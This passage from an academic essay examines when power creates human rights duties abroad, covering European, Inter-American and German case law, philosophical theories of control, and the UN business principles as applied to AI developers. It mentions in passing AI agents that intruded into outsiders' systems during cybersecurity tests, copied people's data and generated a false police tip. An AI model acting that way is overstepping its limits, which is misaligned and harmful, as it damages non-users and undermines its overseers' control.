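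The facts of *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025) were much like those of the 2013 shipwreck. In November 2017, a rubber boat from Libya began to sink in international waters. Italy's rescue centre passed on the distress call, and a Libyan coast guard ship answered it. Some passengers drowned, and the Libyan crew took others back to Libya. Italy had given the Libyan coast guard money, equipment and training. The Court held that this help, without effective control or operational direction, did not give Italy enough influence to create jurisdiction, but it acknowledged that agreements of this kind expose extremely vulnerable people to serious risks.

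Carlier and Frasca (2026), in *Time to ring the Bell*, argue that the decision lets governments escape scrutiny by paying others to do what they may not do themselves. They propose that if victims can produce initial evidence of a link, such as a bilateral agreement and large payments, the state should have to disprove its responsibility. They borrow the idea from the EU's top court, which in 2025 eased the burden of proof for migrants who sue the border agency Frontex, partly because the agency held the relevant information. The proposal would help where a government hides its part in an operation, but it would help less in a case like this one, where the Court knew broadly what Italy had done and held that it was too little.

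In Caster Semenya's case, also from 2025, the Court again found jurisdiction for some rights but not others. Semenya, a South African Olympic champion over 800 metres, objected to World Athletics rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete. She lost at the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne and then in Switzerland's highest court. In *Semenya v. Switzerland*, the Grand Chamber, the European Court's largest bench, held that by hearing her appeal Switzerland had taken on a duty to hear it fairly, and had breached it. But it held that her complaints about discrimination and private life fell outside Swiss jurisdiction, although a chamber of seven judges had found jurisdiction over them in 2023. A test based on interests would have given her a stronger case, because the Swiss court had at least a limited power to set aside the ruling that kept her from racing.

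### Duties without limit

These refusals stem mainly from the fear that the wider test would have no limit. The judges in *Duarte Agostinho* wrote that almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could come within the jurisdiction of any state in the Convention. The Convention would become a global climate treaty, and governments could not tell in advance to whom they owed duties. Third parties that intervened in the case suggested limiting the test to the territory of the Convention's member states, but the Court was not convinced.

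Climate change is about the worst case for the test, however. As the Court stressed, emissions come from ordinary activities such as farming, heating and transport, and they cause harm through a long and unpredictable chain of effects to which every country contributes. None of that is true of the dam, whose engineers could count the people they would drown. Diffuse harm is a good reason not to treat every contribution as control, but the Court used it to support a rule that also excludes direct and predictable harm, apart from deliberate killing.

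A duty can be owed to many people without being heavy. A state's duty not to poison foreigners is owed to about eight billion people, and a government can comply by not poisoning anyone. Duties to admit, rescue or protect, however, become heavier with each additional person. *M.N.* was a claim to admission, and if Belgium had lost, anybody in danger could have placed a duty on any European state by walking into its embassy. Milanovic's distinction would have excluded that claim while allowing claims about a state's own violence.

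The distinction is hard to apply in some cases. *Duarte Agostinho* was formally about failures to regulate, because most emissions come from private activity, but the applicants could as easily have framed it as a demand that states stop doing harm. Some duties to refrain are also very expensive. A country that must stop emitting greenhouse gases has to rebuild much of its economy. So the distinction removes the worry about cost in many cases, particularly those involving force or surveillance, but not in climate change cases.

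Supporters of the wider test also point to its built-in limits. In the Inter-American version, harm must be significant and causally linked to an activity the state controls. Judging by *Sacchi*, these limits seem weak. The committee said that jurisdiction abroad should be interpreted restrictively, but it required no minimum share of global emissions, and by its reasoning almost every state would have jurisdiction over any child who could show significant harm from a warming climate. The European Court's fear looks justified on this point.

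Other reasons the Court gave are less convincing. It correctly noted that the Inter-American Court and the children's committee use a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law has never recognised, but the three treaties use very similar words, so the difference comes from how judges and committee members read them. The Court also saw no risk of a gap in protection, because each state answers for its own share of the problem. Yet under its rule each state answers only to people within its jurisdiction, mostly its own residents. A Portuguese applicant cannot hold Germany responsible for its share, and the judges accepted that people abroad are "outside the remit of that State's democratic process". An article on Verfassungsblog, a German forum for legal debate, calls the outcome odd, because harmful conduct can be attributed to a state under international law while the people it harms have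 no claim under the Convention.

The objection of unlimited reach is therefore strong against the idea that any significant contribution to harm creates jurisdiction, and nearly as strong against the idea that a mere power to help does. It is much weaker where a state's own conduct directly and foreseeably harms people. The same distinction would apply to AI developers. A duty to stop agents from breaking into outsiders' systems would be owed to everyone with a computer, but it would not become more demanding as their number grew. A duty to protect everyone whom a chatbot's users might harm, as Soelberg harmed his mother, would be far more open-ended.

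### Locating the harm at home

The European Court has protected the data of people abroad without adopting the wider test. Joshua Wieder, an American, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian living in Berlin, believed that British intelligence had collected their communications in bulk. Britain replied that they were outside its jurisdiction because they lived elsewhere. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Court held that the interference with their privacy happened in Britain, because that was where the agencies intercepted, searched and used the messages. It compared this with searching a house while the owner is abroad, and so treated the case as falling within Britain's territorial jurisdiction.

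In *A.L. and E.J. v. France*, decided on 24 September 2024, the European Court of Human Rights considered a case about EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones. French investigators had remotely extracted data from its users' devices, including the phones of two men in Britain, and passed it to the British authorities. The Court accepted that France had jurisdiction over both the extraction and the transfer, according to the summary in *Article 1*, the Court's list of leading cases. The men still lost because they had not used the remedies available in French courts.

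In their guide to jurisdiction, the staff of the European Court of Human Rights place cross-border data under the territorial principle, separately from the exceptions to it. This classification fits poorly with what the judges said about climate change. Britain never controlled Wieder and Guarnieri themselves, only their messages, which are among the interests that the right to privacy protects. Zwanenburg discusses the surveillance judgments under the wider test, which he calls functional jurisdiction, and notes that before *Duarte Agostinho* they had suggested the Court was moving towards it.

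A weakness of the approach is that it depends on where the machinery is. A government could intercept the same messages from a ship or a foreign base, and the victims would lose just as much. The approach would also be difficult to extend to harms that cannot be located inside a computer. If software run from one country disables a hospital in another, someone has to decide whether the harm happened where the software was run or where the patients were, and the answer would determine whether the patients had any rights against the state that launched it. Developers face an equivalent problem, which is part of premise 3: whether a model's remote action is the company's own act.

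### Germany's middle position

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further than the European Court without adopting an unlimited test. In May 2020 it ruled on surveillance by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, which was monitoring the communications of foreigners abroad. The complainants were mostly journalists working outside Germany, along with Reporters Without Borders. The court rejected the government's argument that German constitutional rights did not protect them. It reasoned that the constitution binds all German state authority to respect fundamental rights and does not limit that duty to German territory. The privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press therefore protect foreigners abroad against German surveillance.

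The ruling did not require control over the journalists or depend on where the BND kept its equipment. It is close to Milanovic's rule for duties to refrain. It also offers some evidence about the fear of unlimited duties, because it gave people all over the world rights against German surveillance, and the BND was able to carry on working because the duties could be modest. The judges allowed foreign surveillance to continue if the law set proper limits and provided independent oversight, and they gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write such a law. They also accepted that rights could have different content abroad.

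It is harder to decide whether a state must protect people in other countries from harm it causes. In a 2021 climate case, people living in Bangladesh and Nepal argued that Germany had to protect them too. The Constitutional Court did not decide whether Germany owed them such a duty, but held that Germany had not breached one in any event.

The judges were more definite on 15 July 2025, in a case about Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. Two Yemeni men had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012. The United States used a satellite relay station at Ramstein in its drone operations, and the men wanted Germany to do more to ensure that those operations complied with international law. The judges held that Germany has a general responsibility to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, including for foreigners abroad. This becomes a specific duty towards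 particular people only if there is a sufficient connection with German state authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international law.

The men lost because the judges did not find a serious danger of systematic violations. Under a test of control over a person, the case would probably have failed earlier, since no German had power over anyone in Yemen. Under a test that required only a causal contribution, the relay station might have been enough. The Constitutional Court required more than a causal contribution but not power over the victims, and it made up for the weaker connection by requiring a graver wrong.

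A "sufficient connection" test suits supporters and suppliers better than the other tests do. Germany had some ability to object to the lethal drone strikes but could not aim them. Its position is closer to that of a developer whose model someone else misuses than anything in the case law on prisons or occupied towns. However, the test is vague and will give little guidance until judges have decided more cases.

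The tests give different results on the same four examples. Entries containing "probably" or "arguably" extend the reasoning of the rulings to situations the rulings did not cover.

| Test | Prisoner in the state's military jail abroad | Foreigner abroad whose messages the state intercepts at home | Foreigner killed abroad by an ally's drone that relied on a base in the state | Foreigner abroad whom the state's emissions harm |
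|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over an area | Only if the state also holds the territory | No | No | No |
| Control over a person | Yes | No, but the European Court treats the interception as an act at home | Probably not, after *S.S. v. Italy* | No, under *Duarte Agostinho* |
| Control over interests (General Comment 36) | Yes | Probably, if the test extends from life to privacy | Arguably, if the base made a direct and foreseeable difference | Arguably, though the harm is indirect |
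| Control over the source of harm (OC-23/17 and *Sacchi*) | Probably, though the person test already covers it | Probably | Arguably, if the state can control what the base does | Yes, if the harm is significant and foreseeable |
| German constitutional law | Probably, on the 2020 reasoning | Yes | Only with a sufficient connection and a serious danger of systematic violations | Left open in 2021 |

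## Why control would create duties

In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights derived Turkey's duties in northern Cyprus from the fact that it controlled the territory, but did not explain why control should create duties. Premise 1 refers only to "a certain kind of power", and identifying that kind requires knowing why power would create duties. Philosophers and legal theorists have offered four main explanations, which appeal to the vulnerability of people who depend on others, the responsibilities that come with claiming to rule, the loyalty expected of anyone who decides matters on another's behalf, and the wrong of holding power that nobody can check.

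Three examples from the case law help distinguish these explanations: a prisoner in a state's military jail abroad, a dissident poisoned by a state's agents in a foreign city, and a family refused a visa by an embassy. In a fourth example, a passer-by sees a stranger drowning in a canal and could save him by throwing a rope lying on the bank. Nobody else is near. The passer-by did not push the man in and has never met him, but for the next two minutes he can decide whether the man lives.

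Almost everyone thinks the passer-by should throw the rope. German criminal law punishes people who fail to help in an emergency, whereas English law generally does not require a stranger to help. The question here is whether the passer-by owes the man a rescue for the same reason that a state owes its prisoner food. If so, power over someone is enough to create the duty. Otherwise, the state's duty must depend on something that is missing from the passer-by's position.

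### Vulnerability

The simplest explanation comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that we have special duties to particular people because their interests depend heavily on what we do, and that these duties are stronger the more difference our choices make to them. He thought this explained the duties better than the common view that we take them on by consent, for instance by signing a contract or making a promise. Most people think they owe their parents care in old age, though nobody chooses their parents. Breaking a promise, he argued, is wrong largely because someone has come to rely on it. Goodin extended the argument to foreigners, who can also depend on us, and to future generations and animals.

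On this view, any factual power counts, including power its holder never wanted. The jailer's duty is strong because the prisoner cannot get food or a doctor from anyone else. The passer-by's duty is strong for the same reason, and would be weaker if a lifeguard were standing next to him. What an embassy owes a family seeking a visa depends on how much danger the family is in and whether another country would take them. Private people and companies can owe such duties, since most of Goodin's examples are parents, friends and professionals.

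This is close to the reasoning behind the control-over-interests test, which critics attack on similar grounds. Samantha Besson, a Swiss international lawyer, accepts that a state can have a duty only if it is able to fulfil it, but argues in *Extraterritoriality in international human rights law* that "can does not imply ought". This is correct and consistent with Goodin's view, in which the duty comes from ability and dependence together. The passer-by could also buy an ice cream for a man sunbathing on the bank, but has no duty to, because nothing important to the sunbather depends on it.

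A more serious objection concerns who has the right to decide. Ganesh (2016), in *The European Union's Human Rights Obligations Towards Distant Strangers*, points out that an occupying army might keep order better than the government it overthrew, but the law never treats its competence as giving it a right to rule. He compares this to a person who breaks into your house to wash your dishes. She has done you a favour but still wronged you, because she used your property for her purpose, not yours. If duties exist only to protect people's interests, it is hard to explain what she did wrong.

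A defender of Goodin can answer that deciding for oneself is one of a person's interests, and that a duty to protect people does not include a right to run their lives. An army that polices well would then owe the residents safety while it stayed, but would still have to leave. That answer seems good enough, though it means that vulnerability alone does not determine which kinds of help the weaker party may refuse.

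The poisoning of the dissident Alexander Litvinenko is a harder case for Goodin than it first appears, because anybody at the next table in the hotel bar could have put something in his tea. If being open to attack is enough to create a special duty, everyone has special duties to everyone they sit near, and the duties are no longer special. Goodin could reply that the duty not to poison people is a general one. That is surely right, but then Litvinenko's particular vulnerability explains very little about the duty not to poison him.

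### Ruling people and merely affecting them

A robber and a tax inspector can both make you hand over money. The robber has only factual power, the ability to change what happens to you. The inspector also claims authority, a right to demand payment and be obeyed. Several human rights theorists think that only authority creates human rights duties.

Besson's *The Extraterritoriality of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2012) describes jurisdiction as a relationship between an authority and its subjects. Human rights protect people's equal standing under the institutions that govern them, so a state owes these rights to the people it governs. Her later handbook chapter divides the relationship into three elements. The state must have effective control over the person. Human rights bodies usually also require the control to be regular, or capable of becoming so, and they sometimes require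 it to resemble government. A single missile strike therefore does not normally establish jurisdiction. Lea Raible reaches a similar position in *Human Rights Unbound*, arguing that the values of integrity and equality assign duties to public institutions that hold political power over particular individuals. In an earlier article, *Title to Territory and Jurisdiction in International Human Rights Law* (2018), she argues that jurisdiction does not depend on whether a state exercises its power.

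Ganesh draws the line most sharply. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human dignity consists in not being subject to another person's will.
2. An institution that claims authority over people puts them under its will, because it decides for them what they must do.
3. Such a claim is compatible with their dignity only if the institution secures their rights and answers to them.
4. An institution that merely harms people makes no such claim.

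He concludes that institutions owe human rights duties to the people they claim to govern, and that "mere power, no matter how devastating" never creates such duties.

This explains why a state can have duties abroad without sending anybody there. Slovenian legislation stopped Croatian customers from withdrawing foreign currency from the Zagreb branch of a Slovenian bank. In *Kovačić v. Slovenia* (2004), the European Court found that the customers were within Slovenia's jurisdiction. In *Ben El Mahi v. Denmark* (2006), it found no jurisdiction over Moroccans who objected to a Danish newspaper's caricatures of the prophet Muhammad. On Ganesh's view, Slovenia governed the customers because its law changed their legal position, while Denmark at most affected the Moroccans. But in *Kovačić* the Court itself referred to the "effects" of Slovenia's acts, which a supporter of control over interests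 could cite just as well.

Ganesh has a similar explanation for an odd remark in *Al-Skeini* about the earlier case of *Issa v. Turkey*, in which relatives of Iraqi shepherds had alleged, without proving it, that Turkish soldiers crossed the border and shot the shepherds. On his reading, the judges in *Al-Skeini* suggested that Turkey might have had jurisdiction if the soldiers had first taken the shepherds to a nearby cave. This makes little sense if jurisdiction depends on power, because soldiers can refrain from shooting a man wherever he is standing. Ganesh argues that on the way to the cave the soldiers would have been governing the shepherds, if only for a few minutes.

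The distinction between authority and factual power is neat, but it leaves the idea of governing with very little content. Soldiers who march men to their deaths at gunpoint do not obviously claim a right to obedience, and a kidnapper could give the same orders. Ganesh says that in cases of capture the state "figuratively" claims an entitlement to command. If a figurative claim is enough, the difference between authority and factual power depends on whether the victim has to follow orders before he is killed.

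The passer-by gives no orders and claims no right to give any, so he has no duty of this kind. Ganesh contrasts him with a father, who does have authority over his child. The father must save his child from drowning in a puddle because he is responsible for the child, not because he might have pushed the child in. The passer-by may still have a moral duty to help a stranger, but the stranger does not have the claim on him that a person under his care or rule would have.

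The poisoned dissident is the main difficulty for this view. Ganesh, writing five years before *Carter*, accepted that his account would not cover the poisoning of an exiled former agent, and called the result unsettling. He named the gap "Arendt's loophole", after the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who observed that people who belong to no political community lose their protection when they have nothing left but their humanity. Marko Milanovic had already objected that a rule tied to legal authority would give governments an incentive to act outside their own laws whenever they wanted to violate rights.

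Ganesh replies that Milanovic confuses permission to act with authority over a person. A judge who wrongly issues an injunction still binds people until someone discharges it, and the guards in an illegal secret prison still command the inmates. This is a good answer about secret prisons, but for poisonings he relies on criminal law, arguing that such acts are something worse than human rights violations. In Litvinenko's case, however, British prosecutors charged a suspect in 2007 and Russia refused to extradite him. A murder charge is also brought against the killers, whereas his widow brought *Carter* against the state. Besson reads *Carter* as qualifying the requirement that control be regular, which keeps her account closer to the case law but leaves it less clear why regularity mattered.

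Human rights law also gives weak support for control-based duties when the party in control is private. Ganesh says that if your neighbour tortures you in her dungeon, she commits a crime and a civil wrong, but a human rights violation occurs only if society fails to guard you against people like her. Courts mostly agree, although South Africa's Constitutional Court once held that a private landowner had a constitutional duty not to impair pupils' right to basic education by evicting their school. A company whose software deletes a stranger's records does not claim that the stranger must obey it. In *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, Besson suggests that international law could place duties of care directly on multinational companies, but those duties would come from legislation or a treaty, not from the company's power over anybody.

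### Power held on someone else's behalf

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, two law professors, compare the state to a trustee. In private law, trustees, guardians and lawyers have discretionary power over another person's affairs, and with it a fiduciary duty, which is a duty of loyalty and care. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) and earlier work, they start from Immanuel Kant's idea that each person has a right to as much freedom as everyone else can have too, so nobody may impose terms on others just because they can. Some people hold powers over others' interests that those others cannot exercise for themselves, which is compatible with equal freedom only if the holder uses the powers on their behalf. States hold such powers, because individuals cannot make and enforce law on their own. Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude that a state is a fiduciary for everyone subject to its power, and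 that human rights set out the least it must do for them.

Ganesh, whose theory of authority is itself a fiduciary theory, argues that loyalty should come with such power because nobody may both possess and use a person, as they may a thing. An employer uses a worker's skills but does not possess the worker, who can resign. A lawyer who accepts a settlement binds her client and in that sense possesses him, so she may not also use him and must settle for his good, not her own.

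The two explanations overlap, but the fiduciary one potentially covers more. Fox-Decent, whom Ganesh quotes, writes of administrative power over people's "legal or practical interests". A pension fund manager can have such power without issuing any commands. A jailer who decides when a prisoner eats, washes or sees a doctor also has it. The men who poisoned Litvinenko did not, because they were not administering anything for him, and it makes no sense to say that they should have used their power to poison him for his benefit. The passer-by on the bank has nothing to administer either. If he pulls the man into a boat, he starts making decisions for him, such as where to land and whether to call an ambulance, and his position becomes more like a guardian's.

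Many fiduciaries accept the role, but a person can be owed fiduciary duties without having entrusted power to anyone, as children are by their parents. Fox-Decent sets out a Kantian argument that a child has a right to its parents' care because they alone decided to bring it into the world. A duty of loyalty can therefore rest on someone who assumed power over another person without asking, which matters for people whom an AI agent affects without their agreement.

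The comparison with a trustee is strained when the parties are enemies. A British officer guarding Iraqi detainees serves Britain, and the detainees may have tried to kill his colleagues, so it seems absurd to expect him to be loyal to them. The embassy official deciding on a visa has a similar conflict because he also acts for his own country's public. Criddle and Fox-Decent can answer that a trustee whose beneficiaries have conflicting interests must treat them fairly and cannot be devoted to one of them. On this view, the officer may detain and question people but may not torture them for information, because torture would make them instruments of someone else's purpose. The official need not grant the visa but must consider the application fairly. Eyal Benvenisti, another international lawyer, goes further, arguing that governments are trustees for all humanity, which would give the family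 a stronger claim to have their interests counted.

This reply makes the theory workable, but if loyalty shrinks to fairness and a ban on using people, most of the resulting duties could be justified without mentioning trustees. The comparison still adds a duty to account for one's conduct. According to Ganesh, damages for an ordinary civil wrong aim to restore two strangers to being strangers, while a trustee remains answerable to the beneficiary. He finds the same pattern in human rights cases where the European Court has treated a finding of violation as sufficient without awarding money. If Anthropic had held fiduciary power over the Philadelphia police in case B, the absence of any loss would not have excused it from promptly telling them about the false tip.

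Private people can be fiduciaries, since the idea comes from private law. A separate proposal, which belongs with the discussion of platforms, would treat companies that hold data about people as "information fiduciaries".

### Unchecked power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master's mood lasts. Pettit concludes that people are free only if nobody else can interfere with them at will, without having to take their interests and opinions into account. He calls having that power domination. If domination makes people unfree even when the master does nothing, the wrong lies in having the power, and good treatment does not remove it. Removing it takes a check that the weaker person can rely on, such as a law that binds the more powerful one or a court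 that will hear a complaint.

The resulting duty differs from the ones above. A military prison could have kind guards and good food but never let a prisoner see a judge. Goodin would have little to object to, since the prisoners' interests are well looked after, but on Pettit's view the state is still wronging them. This view also helps explain why the European Court gives importance to investigations. In the Storimans case, the Court found no jurisdiction over the missile strike itself but still required Russia to investigate the death. An investigation cannot protect someone who has already died, but it makes the people with power answer to someone.

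On Pettit's account, one person dominates another only if he can interfere with impunity. Anyone with a kitchen knife could stab his neighbour, but he does not dominate the neighbour, because police and courts stand in the way. This condition explains *Carter* better than the European Court's own appeal to physical control. Other people in the hotel bar could also have poisoned Litvinenko, but they would have had to expect a trial. His killers differed in that they could expect their government to shelter them, and they had this power to act with impunity before they poisoned him.

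Pettit's idea of non-domination applies less readily to withholding help. A passer-by who walks past a drowning man fails him but does not interfere with him. Demanding the man's house in exchange for a rope is different, because Pettit holds that a pharmacist interferes with a patient by selling an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms. Refusing a family a visa falls somewhere between failing to help and interfering, because border guards will use force if the family travels without permission. Even if the refusal counts as interference, non-domination would support a right to reasons and an appeal more readily than a right to the visa.

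Some theorists use this idea to argue against duties abroad. They hold that outsiders who take charge of a people to protect its rights dominate that people, however good the results. In a 2009 article that Ganesh quotes, Fox-Decent and Criddle object to foreign control on this ground. Ireland-Piper (2026), in *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security*, reports that Criddle has since argued that a state's laws violate self-determination when they subject another people to "uninvited foreign rule", but that a state may apply norms everyone already accepts. This is a serious objection to governing foreigners for their own good, but it does not apply to a duty not to poison them or read their letters.

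Masters, husbands and employers are among the traditional examples of domination, so private holders of power can be at fault. It is less clear what they must do about it. A husband in the nineteenth century could treat his wife as an equal, but he could not alone repeal the laws that put her at his mercy. Pettit's remedy is mainly for the state to change the law. A company could still set up complaint procedures or submit to outside inspection, but it could usually end these arrangements later, so they would do little to limit its power.

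The explanations lead to the following results. The last row gives the European Court's position for comparison.

| Explanation | Prisoner held abroad | Poisoned dissident | Refused visa | Passer-by at the canal | Private holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Strong duty | Yes, but only as a duty to everyone | Depends on the danger and the alternatives | Strong duty | Yes |
| Authority | Yes | No for Ganesh; arguable for Besson | At most a fair procedure | No | Generally not |
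| Fiduciary power | Yes | No | Fair consideration | No, until he starts making decisions for the man | Yes, with discretion over another's affairs |
| Non-domination | Yes, including a way to complain | Yes, because the killers had impunity | Reasons and an appeal, if refusal counts as interference | No, unless he exploits the man's need | Yes, though the remedy is mainly public law |
| European Court | Yes | Yes | No | No comparable ruling | Hears complaints only against states |

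All four explanations agree about the prisoner because he depends on his jailers, has to obey them, cannot run his own affairs and may have nobody to complain to. This makes premise 1 secure for prisons, but because he has all these features, prison cases cannot show which of them creates the duty. People harmed by an AI agent will seldom have them all. Someone whose records the agent deletes, for example, was vulnerable to it and perhaps had no way of checking it, but it never gave them orders.

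### Rights that need no relationship

The four explanations all assume that a duty depends on some relationship between the powerful party and the person affected. An older idea of human rights requires no such relationship. People have these rights because they are human, so a prisoner and a dissident in a foreign hotel have them equally. Müller, in *States, Human Rights, and Distant Strangers* (2024), bases states' duties abroad on equality and universality. She notes that the post-war treaties had already widened protection from a state's citizens to everyone living on its territory, and she considers it cynical for governments to try to escape human rights by acting across a border.

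If she is right, premise 1 is backwards. A state must not poison foreigners for the same reason it must not poison its own citizens, whatever kind of power it has over the foreigners. Control would determine who is able to violate a right, but it would not be the reason anyone has the right.

The philosophical paper *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations* (2026) uses an example to argue from equality to duty. Suppose a state controls factories whose smoke makes its own residents seriously ill. Nobody doubts that it must regulate the factories. Now suppose the wind carries the same smoke over the border. The people there have the same dignity and suffer the same illness, and the same regulation would protect them. If people have equal worth on both sides of the border, the state owes them the same duty.

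Besson answers that everyone has human rights, but each state owes the corresponding duties only to people under its jurisdiction, just as a child's right to schooling does not bind every school in the world. She accepts that other parts of international law may require the state with the factories to prevent the pollution. That duty need not be owed to the villagers, however, so they may have no right to invoke it. She thinks that treating a mere capacity to harm as jurisdiction would weaken what is distinctive about human rights, which is that a particular person can hold a particular state to account.

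As in *Duarte Agostinho*, the villagers then have no human rights claim against the only government that can close the factories. The 2026 paper argues that this defeats the purpose of a system meant to protect everybody, even for readers who doubt that rights come from human nature.

Müller's starting point is more convincing than Besson's on duties not to harm. Poisoning Litvinenko was wrong whether or not he was under Russian rule. But equality does not determine who has a duty to help. The drowning man had the same claim to everyone's concern, but only one person was standing next to a rope. Power over the outcome must therefore be part of the explanation for duties to help, because it determines who must act. A developer's duty not to break into strangers' systems may therefore need no control principle, but a duty to protect someone like Suzanne Adams from a third person would.

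## Whether the principle applies to companies

Premise 2 is that power creates duties whether or not its holder is a state. Judgments on the European Convention on Human Rights cannot confirm this, because only states have joined the Convention and nobody can sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights. The Convention may bind only states because they claim political authority, or simply because states wrote it. Cases in which companies owe duties to people they have power over are a better test.

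### How human rights law reaches companies

Human rights law applies to companies mostly through governments. A state's duty to protect people's lives includes protecting them from dangerous factories as well as from its own police, so it needs laws that bind private businesses. Shany (2023), in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, describes how courts and UN committees have extended this duty, sometimes to what a country's companies do abroad. In 2017, the UN Human Rights Committee raised allegations that Italian companies had supplied online surveillance equipment to governments with a record of serious abuses, and recommended that Italy ensure its companies respect human rights in their foreign operations. States have also been negotiating a UN treaty on business and human rights. The 2021 draft would require them to make companies look for human rights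 risks and to hold companies liable for abuses, but the treaty duties would still fall mainly on the states.

Shany doubts that this indirect method suits technology companies, which operate worldwide and may depend little on any one country. He describes proposals for companies to owe duties directly to people online. His reason, which is close to the control principle, is that a platform's technology and business model may affect people's digital rights more than government regulation does. But he focuses mostly on the relationship between platforms and their users, so his argument gives less support for duties to a non-user such as Suzanne Adams.

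Some legal systems already impose such duties. South Africa's constitution allows certain rights to bind private persons. In *Daniels v. Scribante* (2017), its Constitutional Court ruled for a woman who lived on a farm and wanted to improve her home at her own expense, against the wishes of those in charge of it. *ICESCR General Comment No 24*, a UN committee's commentary on states' duties concerning business, cites the ruling as an example of positive duties on a private owner. This supports premise 2, since the owner had real power over how she lived. But the constitution's text made the duty possible, and few constitutions contain a similar provision.

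### When private conduct counts as the state's

A state can also be responsible for what a private person does. In May 2016 Habib Mansouri, a Tunisian whose Italian residence permit had expired, arrived in Palermo on the *Splendid*, a ferry belonging to a private Italian company. The border police refused him entry and ordered the captain to take him back to Tunis. The captain could go to prison for up to three years for negligently letting him escape. The ship kept to its timetable and called at two more Italian ports, so Mansouri spent a week on board. He said the crew had locked him in a cabin with a barred metal door. The company said nobody had locked the door and he could walk around the ship while guards followed at a distance.

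In *Case of Mansouri v. Italy* (2025), Italy argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the captain was a private employee whose conduct was not the state's. The Court disagreed. Under Italian law a captain has both private tasks and public powers, and the Court found that he held public powers from the moment the police entrusted him with Mansouri's return. His acts were therefore attributable to Italy. Jurisdiction was a separate and easier question, since the ship flew the Italian flag and Italian law governed the captain's duties. The Court did not decide whose account of the cabin was true. It declared the case inadmissible, and the main complaint failed because Mansouri had not first used the remedies available in Italy. Acconciamessa's *The Presumption of Effectiveness of Domestic Remedies in Mansouri v. Italy* (2025) places the decision in a series of rulings that give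 more weight to the role of national authorities.

By the same reasoning, a government that used a company's AI agent to decide who may enter the country would still be responsible for those decisions, even though a private firm had built the software. The argument for attributing the intrusions in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 to Britain is even simpler, because a government body ran the test. In both examples, attribution makes the state responsible but does not settle what duties the developer has.

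Mansouri's case also shows that the Convention is of little help in assessing premise 2. Suppose the captain had locked up a different passenger out of spite. He would have had the same control over that passenger as over Mansouri, but the act would probably not have been attributed to Italy, and the passenger could have complained in Strasbourg only that Italy had failed to protect him. Italian law would still have given him some protection, since a captain who unlawfully coerces a passenger faces up to thirty months in prison. So a private person with control over someone does have duties to that person. A defender of the authority theory could reply that Italian law puts everyone on board under the captain's authority, which makes him more like a small government than an ordinary employer. The example therefore does not show whether the captain's duties come from his power or his authority.

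### Ruggie's case against influence

The closest idea to a control principle for companies was the UN's "sphere of influence". In 2000 the UN launched the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme that asks companies to support human rights within this sphere. Diagrams showed it as a set of circles, with employees in the middle and suppliers, the marketplace, local communities and governments further out. A company's influence, and presumably its responsibility, declined towards the edge. In 2003 a UN expert body drafted norms that would have obliged multinational companies to protect and fulfil human rights within their spheres of influence. The proposed duties were broadly the same as those of states, so the sphere had to limit a company's duties as jurisdiction limits a state's. The UN Human Rights Commission received the draft coldly and noted that it had never requested one.

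The UN then asked John Ruggie, a political scientist and the main drafter of the Global Compact, to clarify companies' duties. In *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"*, Ruggie (2008) concluded that the sphere of influence was a useful metaphor but a poor way to assign responsibility.

Ruggie's main objection was that "influence" has two meanings. A mining company that pollutes a river has an impact on the people downstream. It may also have leverage over the local police, because the government depends on its taxes. Ruggie held that companies are responsible for their impact, but are responsible for using their leverage only in particular circumstances. Basing responsibility on leverage alone would assume that "can implies ought", and a company would then have to answer for abuses in which it had no part. Besson makes the same objection to basing states' duties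 on control over interests.

He also thought that governments would exploit a rule based on influence. If a profitable company must do whatever it has the power to do, a government can neglect its own duties and wait for public pressure to make the company take over. He did not think closeness was a good substitute for influence, because an internet provider can violate the privacy of people scattered across the world. The same point applies to AI agents, since the people whose data Opus 4.7 copied were not close to Anthropic in any ordinary sense.

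Ruggie considered basing companies' responsibility on control or causation instead of influence, but decided that these tests would be too narrow. Under them, a company could ignore abuses by a supplier it did not legally control, or harm it had contributed to only indirectly. An AI developer could similarly disclaim responsibility for what a hotel chain's booking agent did by arguing that the hotel chain had chosen the agent's instructions.

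This is a good reason not to make control the only basis for a company's duties, but the four-premise argument does not make it the only basis. Under premise 1, a certain kind of power is enough to create a duty, but duties can also arise in other ways. Ruggie's criticism of influence is more damaging, because control over interests is nearly the same as influence. If a developer's power over non-users is only leverage over the people who harm them, defending premise 3 will require answering Ruggie's criticism.

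### What the Guiding Principles require

Ruggie's alternative became the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, a company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in a harm. A company that causes a harm should stop or prevent it. A company that contributes to a harm that someone else also causes should end its own contribution and use whatever leverage it has to reduce what remains. If a company is involved only because a business relationship directly links the harm to its operations, products or services, it should try to prevent or reduce the harm. What it should do then depends on its leverage, how serious the abuse is, how much it needs the relationship, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

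Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should help repair harm they caused or contributed to, even if they did not foresee it. A company that is only linked to the harm is not expected to do this. Companies should also set up complaint procedures for people their activities may affect. These people can complain without being customers or showing that the problem amounts to a human rights abuse. The Principles are not legally binding, and their commentary separates the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which is left largely to national law.

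The UN human rights office's B-Tech project works on applying the Principles to technology companies. The Principles seem fairly simple to apply to cases A and B. In case A, Anthropic caused the harm because its own models did the damage during its own work, though the outside partner that built the cybersecurity tests also contributed. Anthropic should prevent a repetition and help to repair the damage, even if it did not expect the models to behave that way. In case B, a complaint procedure would have been of little use until the police knew who had sent the tip, so the duty to tell them would have to come first.

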